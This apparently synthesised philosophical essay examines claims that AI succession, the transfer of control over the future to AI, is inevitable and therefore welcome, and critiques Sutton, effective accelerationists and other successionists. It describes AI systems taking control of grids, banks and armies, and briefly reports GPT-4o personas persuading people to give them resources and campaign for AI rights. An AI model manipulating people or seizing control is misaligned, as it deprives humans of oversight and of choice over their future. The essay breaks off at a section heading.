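# Is AI Succession Inevitable, and Would That Make It Acceptable?

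## What does it mean to call AI succession inevitable, and who says so?

AI succession is the passing of control over the future from humans to artificial intelligence systems, whether or not humans survive it. During the 2020s, a number of AI researchers, company founders and writers have come to treat it as a real prospect. Some also say that it will happen whatever people do, and that people should therefore be glad of it. The first claim is factual and the second is moral, and either could be true without the other. The moral claim is usually called successionism, the view that AI succession would be good or that people should welcome it.

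Because the definition is based on control, it covers very different futures for people. Humans might die out, or they might live on, perhaps in comfort, while AI systems make every important decision and nobody can take those decisions back. Rule by augmented humans, people who have joined their minds to machines or copied them into software, is a borderline case. Whether it counts as succession depends on how much of the deciding the machine part does. People who say that succession is inevitable often include this case, which makes their claim easier to defend, because it is much more plausible that unmodified humans will lose their lead than that humans will disappear.

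### Sutton's four steps

The best-known argument for inevitability comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from 2025, drew the whole argument out of him:

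1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents around inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", but a moment later softens this to "sort of inevitable". His two claims about research imply that superintelligent agents will exist, and his claim about power implies that they will end up in charge. Only a world authority could stop this, and there isn't one.

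The argument depends mostly on the claim about power, which already contains the word "inevitably". The claim about world authority is weak for a different reason, which is that it describes politics as they now stand. Sutton does not seem to regard it as secure. NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) summarises a June 2025 lecture in Singapore in which he said that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control and urged his audience to resist them. There would be little need to resist a central authority that could never come about, so its absence depends partly on what people, including Sutton, choose to do.

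He also hedges the conclusion more than his slogans suggest. In Singapore he called the development of AI an "unalloyed good", but he told Patel that succession could bring good, less good or bad outcomes. He does not rule out the worst outcome for humans. When David A. Price, writing in the Wall Street Journal, asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

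The argument also doesn't include a date. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, a report on Sutton's 2025 keynote in Edmonton, gives his earlier odds for something like human-level general AI as one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. An event that is certain to happen eventually can still be delayed for a long time, which matters to anyone who thinks the extra time could improve the result.

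Late in the interview Sutton added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. This fits poorly with his claim that succession is inevitable. If succession will come whatever people choose, consent can affect its terms, such as who augments themselves and how fast, but refusal can't stop it. Either Sutton wants consent only to the terms, or he means something weaker by "inevitable" than the word suggests, but he doesn't say which.

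Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion but still declined to endorse succession. He said that a Russian in the 1900s who heard that the tsar was failing and the country needed change would have wanted to know what kind of change before agreeing to it. He wants to alter the course of AI, as far as possible, so that the change is good for humans.

### The missing premise

Patel can hold that position without contradicting himself because the argument for welcoming succession has three parts, and he has granted only one of them:

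- Inevitability premise: AI succession will happen and nobody can prevent it.
- Bridge premise: people should accept whatever will happen and nobody can prevent.
- Conclusion: people should accept AI succession.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This one is valid only with the bridge premise. Without it, the argument has the same form as "a hurricane will hit the town tonight and nobody can stop it, so the town should accept it gladly." The premise may well be true, but the conclusion is absurd, and more evidence that the hurricane is coming would not make the conclusion follow.

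"Accept" is also ambiguous. It can mean believing that something is coming, no longer working against it, or being pleased about it. The townspeople should accept the hurricane in the first sense, because they won't board up their windows unless they believe the forecast.

Advocates rarely state the bridge premise. Sutton (2026) says in the abstract of *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, that one can view AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step", "in which case" people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. Only the words "in which case" connect this view of AI to the moral conclusion. He may mean that people should embrace what is inevitable, or that they should embrace whatever counts as the universe's next big step, and the second would need its own defence. He argued in the same way in his Shanghai keynote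 of September 2025. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he listed the four steps as tenets of realistic forecasting and said of AI that "we should embrace it".

Sutton also gave Patel reasons for optimism that do not depend on inevitability. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a success for that project. He also divides the history of the universe into great stages, from dust and stars through planets and life to designed things, and thinks humans should be proud to bring about the latest. He said that whether to see AIs as offspring or as strangers feels to him like a choice. If these reasons are good, they would be just as good in a world where people could easily prevent succession.

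### Four meanings of "inevitable"

The inevitability premise has its own ambiguity. People in this debate use "inevitable" in at least four senses.

- An outcome is *determined* if earlier causes fix it, and people's own choices are among those causes. If everything is determined, then succession is determined should it happen, and its prevention is determined should people prevent it. Determinism by itself gives no hint as to which.
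- An outcome is *unavoidable by anyone* if it will happen whatever all people together choose to do. The eventual death of the sun is presumably like this.
- An outcome is *unavoidable for a single actor* if no one person, company or state can prevent it, though all of them together perhaps could.
- An outcome is *highly probable on present incentives* if people will very likely bring it about so long as their rewards and penalties stay as they are.

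Suppose a village's only shop is losing money because most households drive to a supermarket, and everyone says its closure is inevitable. That is a good forecast if habits stay the same, and no single household could save the shop by buying its milk there. But the shop would stay open if three hundred households each spent fifteen pounds a week there. When someone proposes a meeting to organise this, a neighbour answers that there is no point, because the closure is inevitable. The neighbour's evidence is only about present habits and what one household can do alone. To show that the meeting is pointless, the neighbour would have to show that the shop would close even if the whole village acted together, and nobody has given any reason to believe that. If the shop does close, the villagers' failure to organise may be one of the causes.

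Sutton's four steps also make it easy to move from a weaker claim to a stronger one in the same way. Humanity's lack of a common authority is a reason to think no single government or laboratory can stop succession. The prediction that researchers will press on past the human level is based on what they now want and what others now pay them to do. Neither step shows that succession would happen even if most of humanity tried to prevent it. That conclusion also requires that humanity could never organise such an effort, which is a stronger claim than that it has not done so yet.

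The same ambiguity turns up in conversation. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes talking to a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected AI to rule humanity permanently once superintelligence arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point". He may well be right if "we" means his employer, but the claim is far larger if it means everyone, including him and the others whose work would have to stop. Teslo objects to how resigned he was, as if somebody somewhere else had already settled what humans would be for.

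### Who holds which view

Sutton thinks succession is inevitable and, on the whole, good. Ginevra Davis takes a similar view in *The Silicon Man*, an essay in the magazine Arena. She writes of the "inevitable coming of digital superintelligence" and proposes that building it could be the meaning of human life. She recognizes that a purpose alone would not be enough, and borrows a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick: if humans learned that aliens had bred them for food, they would know their purpose but would hardly embrace it. Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, takes roughly the same position as Sutton and Davis. The start-up Mechanize, which aims to automate work, defends the factual part of the view by arguing that technology follows a largely fixed path.

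The man Teslo met thinks succession is unstoppable and regrets it. He told her it was not his "preferred outcome", though it was better than the one he feared most, in which everybody dies. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will favour AIs over humans, and he offers this as a warning he hopes people will act on.

Others think people can still avoid succession. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, says there is an option "where AI is just a tool for us". A milder version of this view emerged from a 2023 panel in Toronto, where Sutton urged people not to resist the rise of AI. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat lists among the panel's takeaways and points of agreement that technology often appears to advance along an inevitable path, but that history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual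 decisions can matter.

Elon Musk is harder to classify, because his tone has changed more than his forecast. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added, "Unfortunately, that is increasingly probable." A bootloader, as Davis explains, is a small program that starts a computer's main program and then goes idle. In April 2025 Musk wrote that humanity "increasingly appears" to be that bootloader, but left out the "unfortunately". On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

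Readers disagreed at once about what Musk meant. Émile Torres collects several reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, took the post to show that Musk "is ready to replace humans with machines", and Geoffrey Miller thought it had finally made Musk's endgame clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI read it as a claim that humans are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) is milder, and reports that Musk now presents what he once warned about as a possible success, though he is still concerned about AI safety.

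The context of the bootloader post is a reason to read it cautiously. Mike Pearl (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on ‘Super Intelligence’* that Musk had just announced he would say "SI" instead of "AI", following an executive order by President Trump. The post was an aside in reply to a user who recalled that Musk had used the term in 2014. Read literally, it describes what would count as success for a bootloader and leaves open whether humans survive. Marcus's reading goes further than that. Still, a bootloader has no control once the main program is running, so the metaphor includes a loss of human control, and Musk now attaches the word "success" to it. He doesn't say in the post whether anyone could prevent this.

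Many successionists do not rely on inevitability. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes one of their gatherings, which she attended, an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness and asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further. His argument is about whether succession would be good. Campaigning for a worthy successor would make little sense unless an unworthy one were also possible, so Faggella has to treat at least the kind of successor we get as undecided.

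The guests had different ideas of what succession would involve. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, since AIs learn from human writing and something of the human spirit would live on. Samuel concludes that the view is no longer fringe, and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Their attendance is weak evidence of how common the view is, because people could attend without holding it (Carson made his plea for AI as a tool at the same symposium), and she could name only the keynote speakers. Her account does show that some people who build these systems hold the view in its most extreme form.

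Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the word "successionism", arguing that it picks out people who want wholly separate machines to displace humanity and so hides a larger group who want transformed humans or uploaded minds to do it. Torres separates a "coexistence view", on which these posthumans would live alongside ordinary people, from a "replacement view", on which they would supplant them, but thinks coexistence would lead to replacement because posthumans would have no reason to keep useless rivals for resources. The complaint about the label is fair, and is a good reason to define succession by who holds control and to treat augmented humans as a separate case. Torres also charges that people who hope to merge with machines are in effect in favour of human extinction, but this follows only if coexistence is certain to lead to replacement. Torres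 admits that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the examples, would probably never say that the species should die out.

A rival term, "handoverism", appeared in November 2026. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the first part of a series on the subject, defines it as the idea that humanity "will, or should," hand control of its future to AI, gently and by choice. The definition combines a forecast and a recommendation as if the difference hardly mattered.

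## Does it follow that what will happen is good?

Parekh's phrase "will, or should" joins two kinds of claim that the Scottish philosopher David Hume thought nobody should join without an explanation. *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a paragraph from *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), describes a habit Hume had noticed in every moral system he had read. The author reasons for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then switches without notice to using "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. Hume objects that "ought" expresses "some new relation", so a writer who introduces it should explain how it follows from the earlier statements, something that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable".

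The is-ought gap is the thesis that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. Because of this gap, the argument for welcoming AI succession needs a premise linking what will happen to what is good, and people who share a forecast can choose opposite premises. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), for example, took up the idea that machines are the next stage of evolution. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* recalls that his Erewhonians responded by destroying most of their machines.

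### How strong is the gap?

Stated as baldly as that, the thesis is false. The logician Arthur Prior found counterexamples in 1960, and Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of that name, sets out one of them. Start from the fact that the English commonly drink tea. It follows that either they commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot, because an either/or statement is true whenever one of its halves is. Suppose that this either/or statement counts as moral. Then a plain fact has entailed a moral statement. Suppose instead that it counts as factual. Then add the further factual premise that the English do *not* commonly drink tea, and the two together entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot. (Prior was a New Zealander.)

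The trick doesn't help successionists, because the first inference would be just as valid if "shot" were replaced with "pampered". Russell's proof generalizes this point. In the standard logic of obligation, something ought to be so if it is so in every "ideal" world, meaning every possible world where things are as they should be. Changing the list of ideal worlds never affects whether "AI systems will control the future" is true, but it can make "AI systems ought to control the future" false. Russell proves that premises unaffected by such changes entail a conclusion that can be affected only when, as with Prior's tea, the conclusion would have stayed true under every change to the list. A forecast alone therefore doesn't entail that AI systems ought to control the future.

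The result is narrower than people sometimes suppose. Russell proves matching barriers between the past and the future and between particular cases and general rules. As Pigden points out, nobody infers from these that statements about the future can't be true, so the is-ought gap gives no support to the idea that moral claims are mere opinion. Forecasters cross from past to future by adding an assumption, for example that a trend will continue, and then defending it. Successionists are free to do the same with a moral premise. (The principle that "ought implies can" looks like an exception to the gap, but at most it cancels a duty, and it never makes an outcome good.)

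### "More evolved" and "better"

A successionist could try to close Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" by defining "good" as "what will prevail". "AI will prevail" would then entail "AI succession is good". The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked definitions of this type in *Principia Ethica* (1903; chapter 2, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Standard Ebooks edition). If "good" meant some natural property, he argued, then "whatever has this property is good" would be as empty as "whatever has this property has this property". But people who make such claims think they are telling others something, and others can sensibly doubt it.

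Moore's example is health. Suppose a scientist defines health as the normal state of an organism. Health in the everyday sense is obviously good, but it remains "an open question" whether being normal is good, and the excellence of Socrates or Shakespeare was not normal. Moore compares confusing these two senses of "health" to reasoning that, because "bull" can mean either an Irish joke or an animal, the joke and the animal must be the same thing.

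Philosophers dispute Moore's point much more than Hume's. Hume's point is about which conclusions follow from which premises and needs no theory of goodness, whereas Moore's is about the meaning of the word "good." The usual objection to Moore is that people could once sensibly doubt that water is H2O, and they would have been wrong, so goodness might turn out to be a natural property even though the question feels open. This objection seems right, but it shows only that this is possible. Chemists had to find evidence about water, and a successionist who says that goodness just is evolutionary success would have to find evidence for that too.

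Moore's main target was Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who did most to apply evolution to ethics. Spencer constantly used "more evolved" as if it meant "higher". He spent two chapters of *The Data of Ethics* arguing that peaceful, cooperative conduct appears late in evolution, then said that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it comes to have these features. Moore replied that Spencer had shown only that such conduct is more evolved. But Moore admitted that Spencer does not fit this criticism neatly, because Spencer's next chapter makes the goodness of evolved conduct depend on whether life brings more pleasure than pain. That supplies the missing moral premise and makes Spencer mainly a hedonist, someone who thinks pleasure is the only good.

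Darwin's theory contains no ranking of this sort. Moore observed that if the earth cooled, a species people think "infinitely lower" might outlive them, because "the fittest" means only the fittest to survive. He remarked drily of Europeans who thought themselves a higher race because they were outliving Native Americans, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." He also denied that upward development is a law of nature. He thought it had happened under particular conditions, and that under others the same laws could bring about human extinction. Sutton's great stages of the universe, from dust to designed things, have the same weakness, because they are ordered by time and the word "step" makes the latest sound like the highest.

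### Huxley against the cosmic process

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, had gone further than Moore ten years earlier. In "Evolution and Ethics", a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893, he called the struggle for existence the "cosmic process" and argued that moral progress consists in opposing it. People win the struggle through ruthless self-assertion, while acting morally means restraining themselves and helping their rivals, so that as many as possible become fit to survive. Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but the feelings of thieves and murderers had evolved too, so the fact that a feeling evolved does not justify it.

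He probably overstated the conflict, since cooperation often helps those who practise it survive. But the weaker claim that something can succeed without being good is enough to rebut Spencer.

Huxley thought that life on earth would one day pass its peak and decline, and that human intelligence could hardly prevent this. He still urged people to fight the cosmic process, because they could improve conditions for longer than all of recorded history. So he accepted a kind of inevitability premise but rejected the bridge premise. Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, a reply published that August, called this "not a cheerful prospect" and feared that humanity might get the worst of the contest. His fear gives no reason to think that the cosmic process should win.

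### "Coming might is right"

Karl Popper, an Austrian philosopher, encountered the same inference in politics. He decided to write a book against it when Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, according to Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025). He wrote the book while teaching in New Zealand and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, thought of it as part of his "war effort".

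Popper (1945) argues in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that people who take their morality from the direction of history believe that "coming might is right". He calls this view moral futurism. He considers it a version of moral positivism, which its holders think they have escaped. Moral positivism is the doctrine that the only moral standard is the one that now exists, and therefore that might is right. A moral positivist cannot criticise the present order, and a moral futurist cannot criticise the coming one, because in each case that order sets the moral standard. The future might start tomorrow or in 500 years, so the two views differ only in degree. Moral futurists like to accuse conservatives of cowardice for siding with the powers that be, but Popper thinks it is no braver to side with "the powers that will be", as moral futurists do.

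Suppose that after France surrendered in June 1940, someone in occupied Europe made the plausible forecast that Germany would win the war. If whichever side is going to win is in the right, this person would also have had to conclude that the regime's persecution of the Jews was beyond criticism and that the resistance was wrong. When the forecast changed a few years later, they would have had to reverse both judgements, even though the acts were the same.

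A futurist could answer that only the actual winner counts, so the forecaster of 1940 made an ordinary mistake. But that would mean the regime's crimes were wrong because it lost, and would have been right if it had won. Nor does it help to say that AI succession is inevitable and a German victory never was, because the regime would have been no better if its victory had been inevitable. The futurist also has no date at which to decide who has won. Popper notes that nobody will live to witness the "ultimate" outcome of present events. If the final outcome sets the standard, AI successors will presumably fail it too, because the stars will burn out.

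Popper also denied that anyone could make such forecasts reliably, but the objection to moral futurism holds even if they can. He thought that belief in historical laws had killed people. Marcuse (1959), in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, quotes the dedication of Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* to victims of the belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". Few successionists would describe their own view as moral futurism, and many would say they welcome AI because it will be good, whether or not it is bound to win. The objection applies only to those who offer the forecast itself as the reason to welcome AI.

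### The argument from thermodynamics

The founders of effective accelerationism offer a reason that looks more scientific. The best known is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes the central passage of Verdon's statement of principles, though Kulveit thinks successionism is "false and dangerous".

Jezos begins with dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England about how life could have started. When an outside source keeps supplying energy, matter may rearrange itself in ways that absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. Jezos concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into more entropy (roughly, how spread out energy has become). He then writes that one goal of the movement is to acknowledge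 this principle and help it accelerate.

The word "exponentially" comes from real physics. Jezos cites results by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, and the relevant one can be written simply. For a small system that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T,

probability of a change ÷ probability of its exact reversal = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat that the change releases into the surroundings and k is a fixed number, Boltzmann's constant. If a change releases 20 times kT, which is a minute amount of heat by everyday standards, it is about 485 million times as likely as its own reversal. Changes that give off a lot of heat therefore tend to stick. England's suggestion is that a long series of such changes can leave matter in arrangements that are unusually good at absorbing energy from their source.

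This formula compares a change with its own reversal. Jezos makes a much broader claim, because he compares whole futures. The state matter ends up in also depends on where it starts and the barriers to changing. A diamond would release energy by turning into graphite, but at room temperature the barrier is so high that it stays a diamond. So the physics doesn't imply that the possible future that uses the most energy will happen.

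Even if it did, the value would enter only with the word "goal". Everything before that word is about what is likely, and Jezos adds in brackets that by "favors" he means probability. He then makes a recommendation without a premise connecting it to those claims, which is what Hume complained of. The change is easy to miss because in ordinary speech people favour what they approve of. Jezos also writes that matter extracts "energy and utility" from its environment, but utility is not a quantity in thermodynamics. Moore had already objected to a similar argument by the physicist John Tyndall, who advised people to "conform to the laws of matter". Moore's objection was that this puts physics in the place of ethics.

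A wildfire and a hospital both turn free energy into entropy, and a large wildfire does it much faster. Anyone who prefers the hospital is therefore judging by something other than the rate of entropy production. Jezos also urges people to speed the process up "rather than attempt to decelerate it", which makes sense only if they could slow it down. His argument therefore depends on people having some control over the outcome, or at least its timing.

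Over the past two centuries, greater energy use has mostly gone along with longer lives, more knowledge and less poverty, and a defender could cite this in reply. But that reply treats these gains as what is good, and energy use as a rough sign of them. It is unclear whether energy use would still be a reliable sign in a world run by AI systems.

### Premises that could repair the argument

Successionists can accept all of this and supply the moral premise openly. At least four candidates deserve a hearing.

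The reply about energy depends on a special case of the claim that *selection tracks value*, meaning that whatever wins a long competition tends to be better than what it beats. Moore allowed that someone could believe this without committing a fallacy, since what is more evolved might also be better, or might regularly occur alongside what is better. But he argued that to find out, we would first have to settle what is good and then check the products of evolution against it point by point, after which we would hardly need evolution as a guide. A modern defence would more plausibly appeal to societies than to species. *Moral Teleology* (Sauer 2023) defends a theory of progress on which social mechanisms keep pushing societies towards moral improvement. Even if that theory is right, those mechanisms have always included people with moral feelings, as when slaves revolted and readers of their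 stories changed their minds. A competition among AI systems for customers and computing power might include nothing similar.

If selection did favor what is more valuable, AI's victory would be evidence of its merit. That evidence would come from how AI won rather than from the fact that its victory was inevitable. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would also be inevitable, but it would not be better than the people it killed.

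Sutton's talk of the universe's next step suggests a different premise, that *the universe's point of view outranks ours*. The roboticist Hans Moravec, an early advocate of succession, imagined a civilisation that would spread outwards from the sun, "converting nonlife into mind". The New Atlantis describes how, in this outlook, special concern for humanity comes to look like "speciesism", a prejudice in favour of one's own species. Taken literally, the premise requires the universe to have preferences, and there is no reason to believe it does. The premise is more plausible if the universe's point of view is a figure of speech for impartiality. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the phrase this way when he said that one individual's good matters no more than another's.

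Impartiality is a serious moral principle, and it may well require people to count the interests of AI systems, if these have any, but it also requires them to count the interests of some eight billion humans. Whether succession would be good then depends on who would live in the future, how well their lives would go, and what would happen to the people alive at the time. The answer is the same whether or not anyone could prevent succession, so inevitability would not make it good.

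Many successionists seem to assume that greater intelligence brings better values. For this to be true, a more intelligent mind would have to be better at finding out what is good, and would also have to care about what it found. Knowing does not guarantee caring, since human fraudsters often know that fraud is wrong. The opposing view, which AI researchers call the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal.

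Humans would also struggle to check whether the successors' world was good. The New Atlantis compares them to a lemur-like ancestor of humanity, who could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified to find itself in one. Its terror would not show that human life is bad, but the comparison does mean that nobody can tell how good the successors' world is from its strangeness or power. An AI's success in persuading people would not settle the matter either. Kulveit points out that characters played by GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, have already talked people into giving them resources and campaigning for AI rights, and few other people would want GPT-4o to run the future. If the premise were still true, it would give people a reason to build such minds even if they could easily refrain, so inevitability would add nothing to the argument.

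The last candidate is that *people should be humble about their own preferences*. Past generations defended slavery, so perhaps today's attachment to human control will look just as bad to whoever comes later. The writer Holden Karnofsky, who takes this sort of worry seriously, says in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that he wants to make decisions that will look better after a great deal of moral progress, which he distinguishes from the mere passage of time. He cares about the opinion of a future self who has learned and reflected more. In *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, the LessWrong discussion of his post, one commenter warned that a future self might have been brainwashed, but thought that deferring to it was probably still reasonable. This concession is hard to extend to AI successors, whose opinions need not come from anyone's reflection on human values.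 A successionist would have to show that the successors had learned what people would have learned, and had not simply arrived later.

Humility also applies to the preference for succession. Kulveit argues that people understand consciousness and value too poorly to risk destroying them forever, and that a wiser humanity could still choose a handover later. He accuses successionists of switching between the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable and the bold claim that the form likely to arrive by default is good. Humility fits the modest claim much better, because being unsure what matters is mainly a reason to wait.

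If no one can prevent succession, people cannot keep the choice open indefinitely, and the case for waiting fails or shrinks to a case for delay. But removing this objection does not give someone a reason to welcome succession if they cannot tell whether the outcome would be good.

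## Could an unavoidable replacement still be bad, and could anyone be blamed for it?

If nobody can prevent AI succession, it seems to follow that nobody has a duty to prevent it. This step relies on the principle that "ought implies can", which means that a person ought to do something only if they can do it. The contrapositive, which is equivalent, is that a person who can't do something has no duty to do it. Searle, in *Barriers to Entailment by Gillian Russell*, repeats an example from Russell's book in which, if Ali ought to donate blood, then Ali can, so if Ali can't, it is not the case that Ali ought to. King points out in *‘Ought Implies Can’* that people mostly use the contrapositive, to show that somebody has no duty.

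Successionists can use it in the same way. If succession is inevitable, they can conclude that people who feel bound to stop it are mistaken about their duties. But this doesn't show that people should accept succession. It could still be a catastrophe, and particular people could still be to blame for it.

### An "ought" from an "is"?

Inferring "has no duty" from "cannot" looks like the kind of step Hume found inconceivable, because the premise is about abilities and the conclusion is about obligations. The philosopher George Mavrodes raised this puzzle in 1964, and Russell uses it in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022) to work out exactly what the is-ought gap rules out.

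In her logic, the ideal worlds that determine what ought to be so come from a wider list of possible worlds. If preventing succession is impossible, humans don't prevent it in any world on the list, so they don't prevent it in any ideal world, whichever worlds count as ideal. "Humans ought to prevent succession" is therefore false on every moral standard.

This inference falls under the same exception to Hume's law as Prior's tea example. The fact rules out every world that a different standard could have picked out, so the conclusion stays true whatever standard is used. The inference is valid, but it can't count in favour of succession, because its conclusion holds equally on the standards of someone who thinks human extinction would be the worst thing that could happen.

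The same logic has another result that a successionist might like better. Russell includes among its valid principles that whatever is necessary ought to be so. If succession happens in every world on the list, it happens in every ideal world, so "succession ought to happen" is true in this logic. This result is too trivial to supply the missing bridge premise, because the same reasoning implies that the sun ought to rise tomorrow and that an asteroid nobody can deflect ought to hit the earth. The ideal worlds are only the best ones on the list, and they may still be bad.

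The result also depends on leaving every world where humans keep control off the list. That makes sense if the list contains only what people can still bring about, but not if we are asking how good or bad succession would be, because we need to compare it with an alternative.

### How things should be and what to do

Schroeder's *Ought, Agents, and Actions* (2010) separates these two questions with the story of Luckless Larry. Larry's parents and siblings have died, his wife has left him, he has lost his job and health insurance, and he has kidney disease. As a matter of justice, Larry ought to win the lottery. But if he asked you what he ought to do, you wouldn't tell him to win the lottery.

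Schroeder calls the "ought" in the remark about justice evaluative, because it concerns how things would be if they were ideal. The "ought" in Larry's request for advice is deliberative. It settles what to do, and a person who doesn't do what they ought to in this sense is accountable for that. In Schroeder's view, the deliberative "ought" implies "can", but the evaluative "ought" does not, since it can be true that Larry ought to win the lottery even though winning is not in his power.

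Tappolet, in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, gives another example, taken from the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood: "Milton ought to be alive." Milton died in 1674, and nobody can bring him back. King's example is that people ought to be able to live forever. Death is perhaps the best comparison with succession, because people have always known that it is unavoidable and most still think it is bad. Epicurus denied that death is bad for the person who dies, on the grounds that the dead feel nothing. That argument, if sound, applies equally to deaths that a doctor could have prevented, so it doesn't depend on death being unavoidable.

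Some philosophers would object that this separates value from "ought" too sharply. Tappolet describes a view, going back to Franz Brentano, that a thing is good if it is appropriate to approve of it. But even on that view, an asteroid that nobody can stop can be bad, because horror can be an appropriate attitude to it.

So even if AI succession is inevitable, that doesn't settle whether it would be bad. The question also matters in practice, because hardly anyone can be certain that succession is inevitable. Someone who is 99 per cent sure still has to decide how much effort to put into the 1 per cent chance of avoiding it, and that depends on how bad succession would be.

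### Does "ought" really imply "can"?

The principle is popular but disputed. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) collects the main arguments on each side. R. M. Hare supports the principle with an example in which a gale is driving his boat onto the French coast. He can't sensibly deliberate about whether to land in France, and the principle explains why. David Copp supports it with the example of Aurelia, who sees a man drowning but couldn't get past the sharks between them. Her inability seems enough to show that she has no duty to rescue him.

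Peter Vranas defends the principle that "ought" implies "can", but he discusses an apparent counterexample. A student promises to hand in a paper by 9 a.m. but goes to the cinema instead of writing it. At 8:57 the student tells the professor that there is no paper to hand in, so there can't be an obligation to hand one in. Most people feel that this excuse lets the student off far too easily. Duties that come with a role also seem to count against the principle. Teachers ought to explain things clearly, and this seems true even of teachers who can't.

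Bradley's solution is contextualist. He thinks the meaning of "ought" depends on the conversation, as the meaning of "tall" does when people are discussing basketball players. When people express an ideal, they consider a wide range of possibilities, and "ought" doesn't imply "can". When they deliberate or give advice, they consider only what the person can still do, so "ought" does imply "can". When they assign blame, inability excuses a person unless it is that person's own fault. At 8:57, "hand in a paper" is useless advice, but the student still should have handed one in, in the sense that matters for blame.

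Suppose that by 2040 nobody can stop succession, because AI systems run the power grids, the banks and most of the world's armies. The companies and governments that put them there would be in the student's position. Telling them to stop it would be useless by then, but they couldn't use their helplessness as an excuse if they had knowingly brought it about, though someone born in 2030 could. Bradley defends his exception by appealing to people's responsibility for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and a developer who has spent years calling succession inevitable would struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

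King has argued elsewhere for rejecting "ought implies can" altogether. That would be worse for successionists, because even if nobody could prevent succession, it would not follow that nobody has a duty to prevent it.

A more radical argument uses "ought implies can" to do away with duty. If earlier causes determine everything, nobody can ever act differently than they do, so nobody has ever had a duty to act differently, and nobody has ever failed in a duty. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji adds another principle, that a person ought to do something only if they are also able *not* to do it. Given both principles, determinism leaves no duties at all.

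Haji's extra principle is hard to believe. Most nurses couldn't bring themselves to smother a healthy patient, but they still have a duty not to. The rest of the argument depends on what "can" means. King describes a common understanding of ability, on which people can do what they would do if they tried and had the opportunity. Determinism doesn't remove this kind of ability, because a driver who ran a red light would still have stopped if she had braked. The argument may succeed on a stricter meaning of "can", but then it would also excuse every murderer and everyone who resists succession, so it gives AI developers no special defence.

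### Who cannot?

An engineer can resign, a company can close its own AI programme, and a state can stop the companies on its territory. Perhaps none of these steps would prevent succession on its own, but they might still work together, just as six people may be able to push a car up a hill when none of them could do it alone.

A group can do what no member can do alone only if each member is able to do something that, combined with what the others do, would produce the result. Six people scattered around a city meet this condition even if none of them knows about the car, but it would be odd to blame them for leaving it at the bottom of the hill. A better condition for judging blame is stricter and requires that the members also have a workable way to organise. They need to know what the task is and who else could help, and they need some reason to expect the others to turn up.

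A group that fails the demanding condition today may meet it next month if someone organises it, so a lack of organisation doesn't leave its members with nothing to do. Someone who can't move the car alone may still have a duty to look for five others, and to push if they come. The same goes for AI developers, who are few enough to know who the others are. Each can truthfully say that it has no duty to prevent succession single-handed, but its inability to do so alone doesn't settle whether it has a duty to help organise a joint effort or join one that others have started.

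### "If I don't, someone else will"

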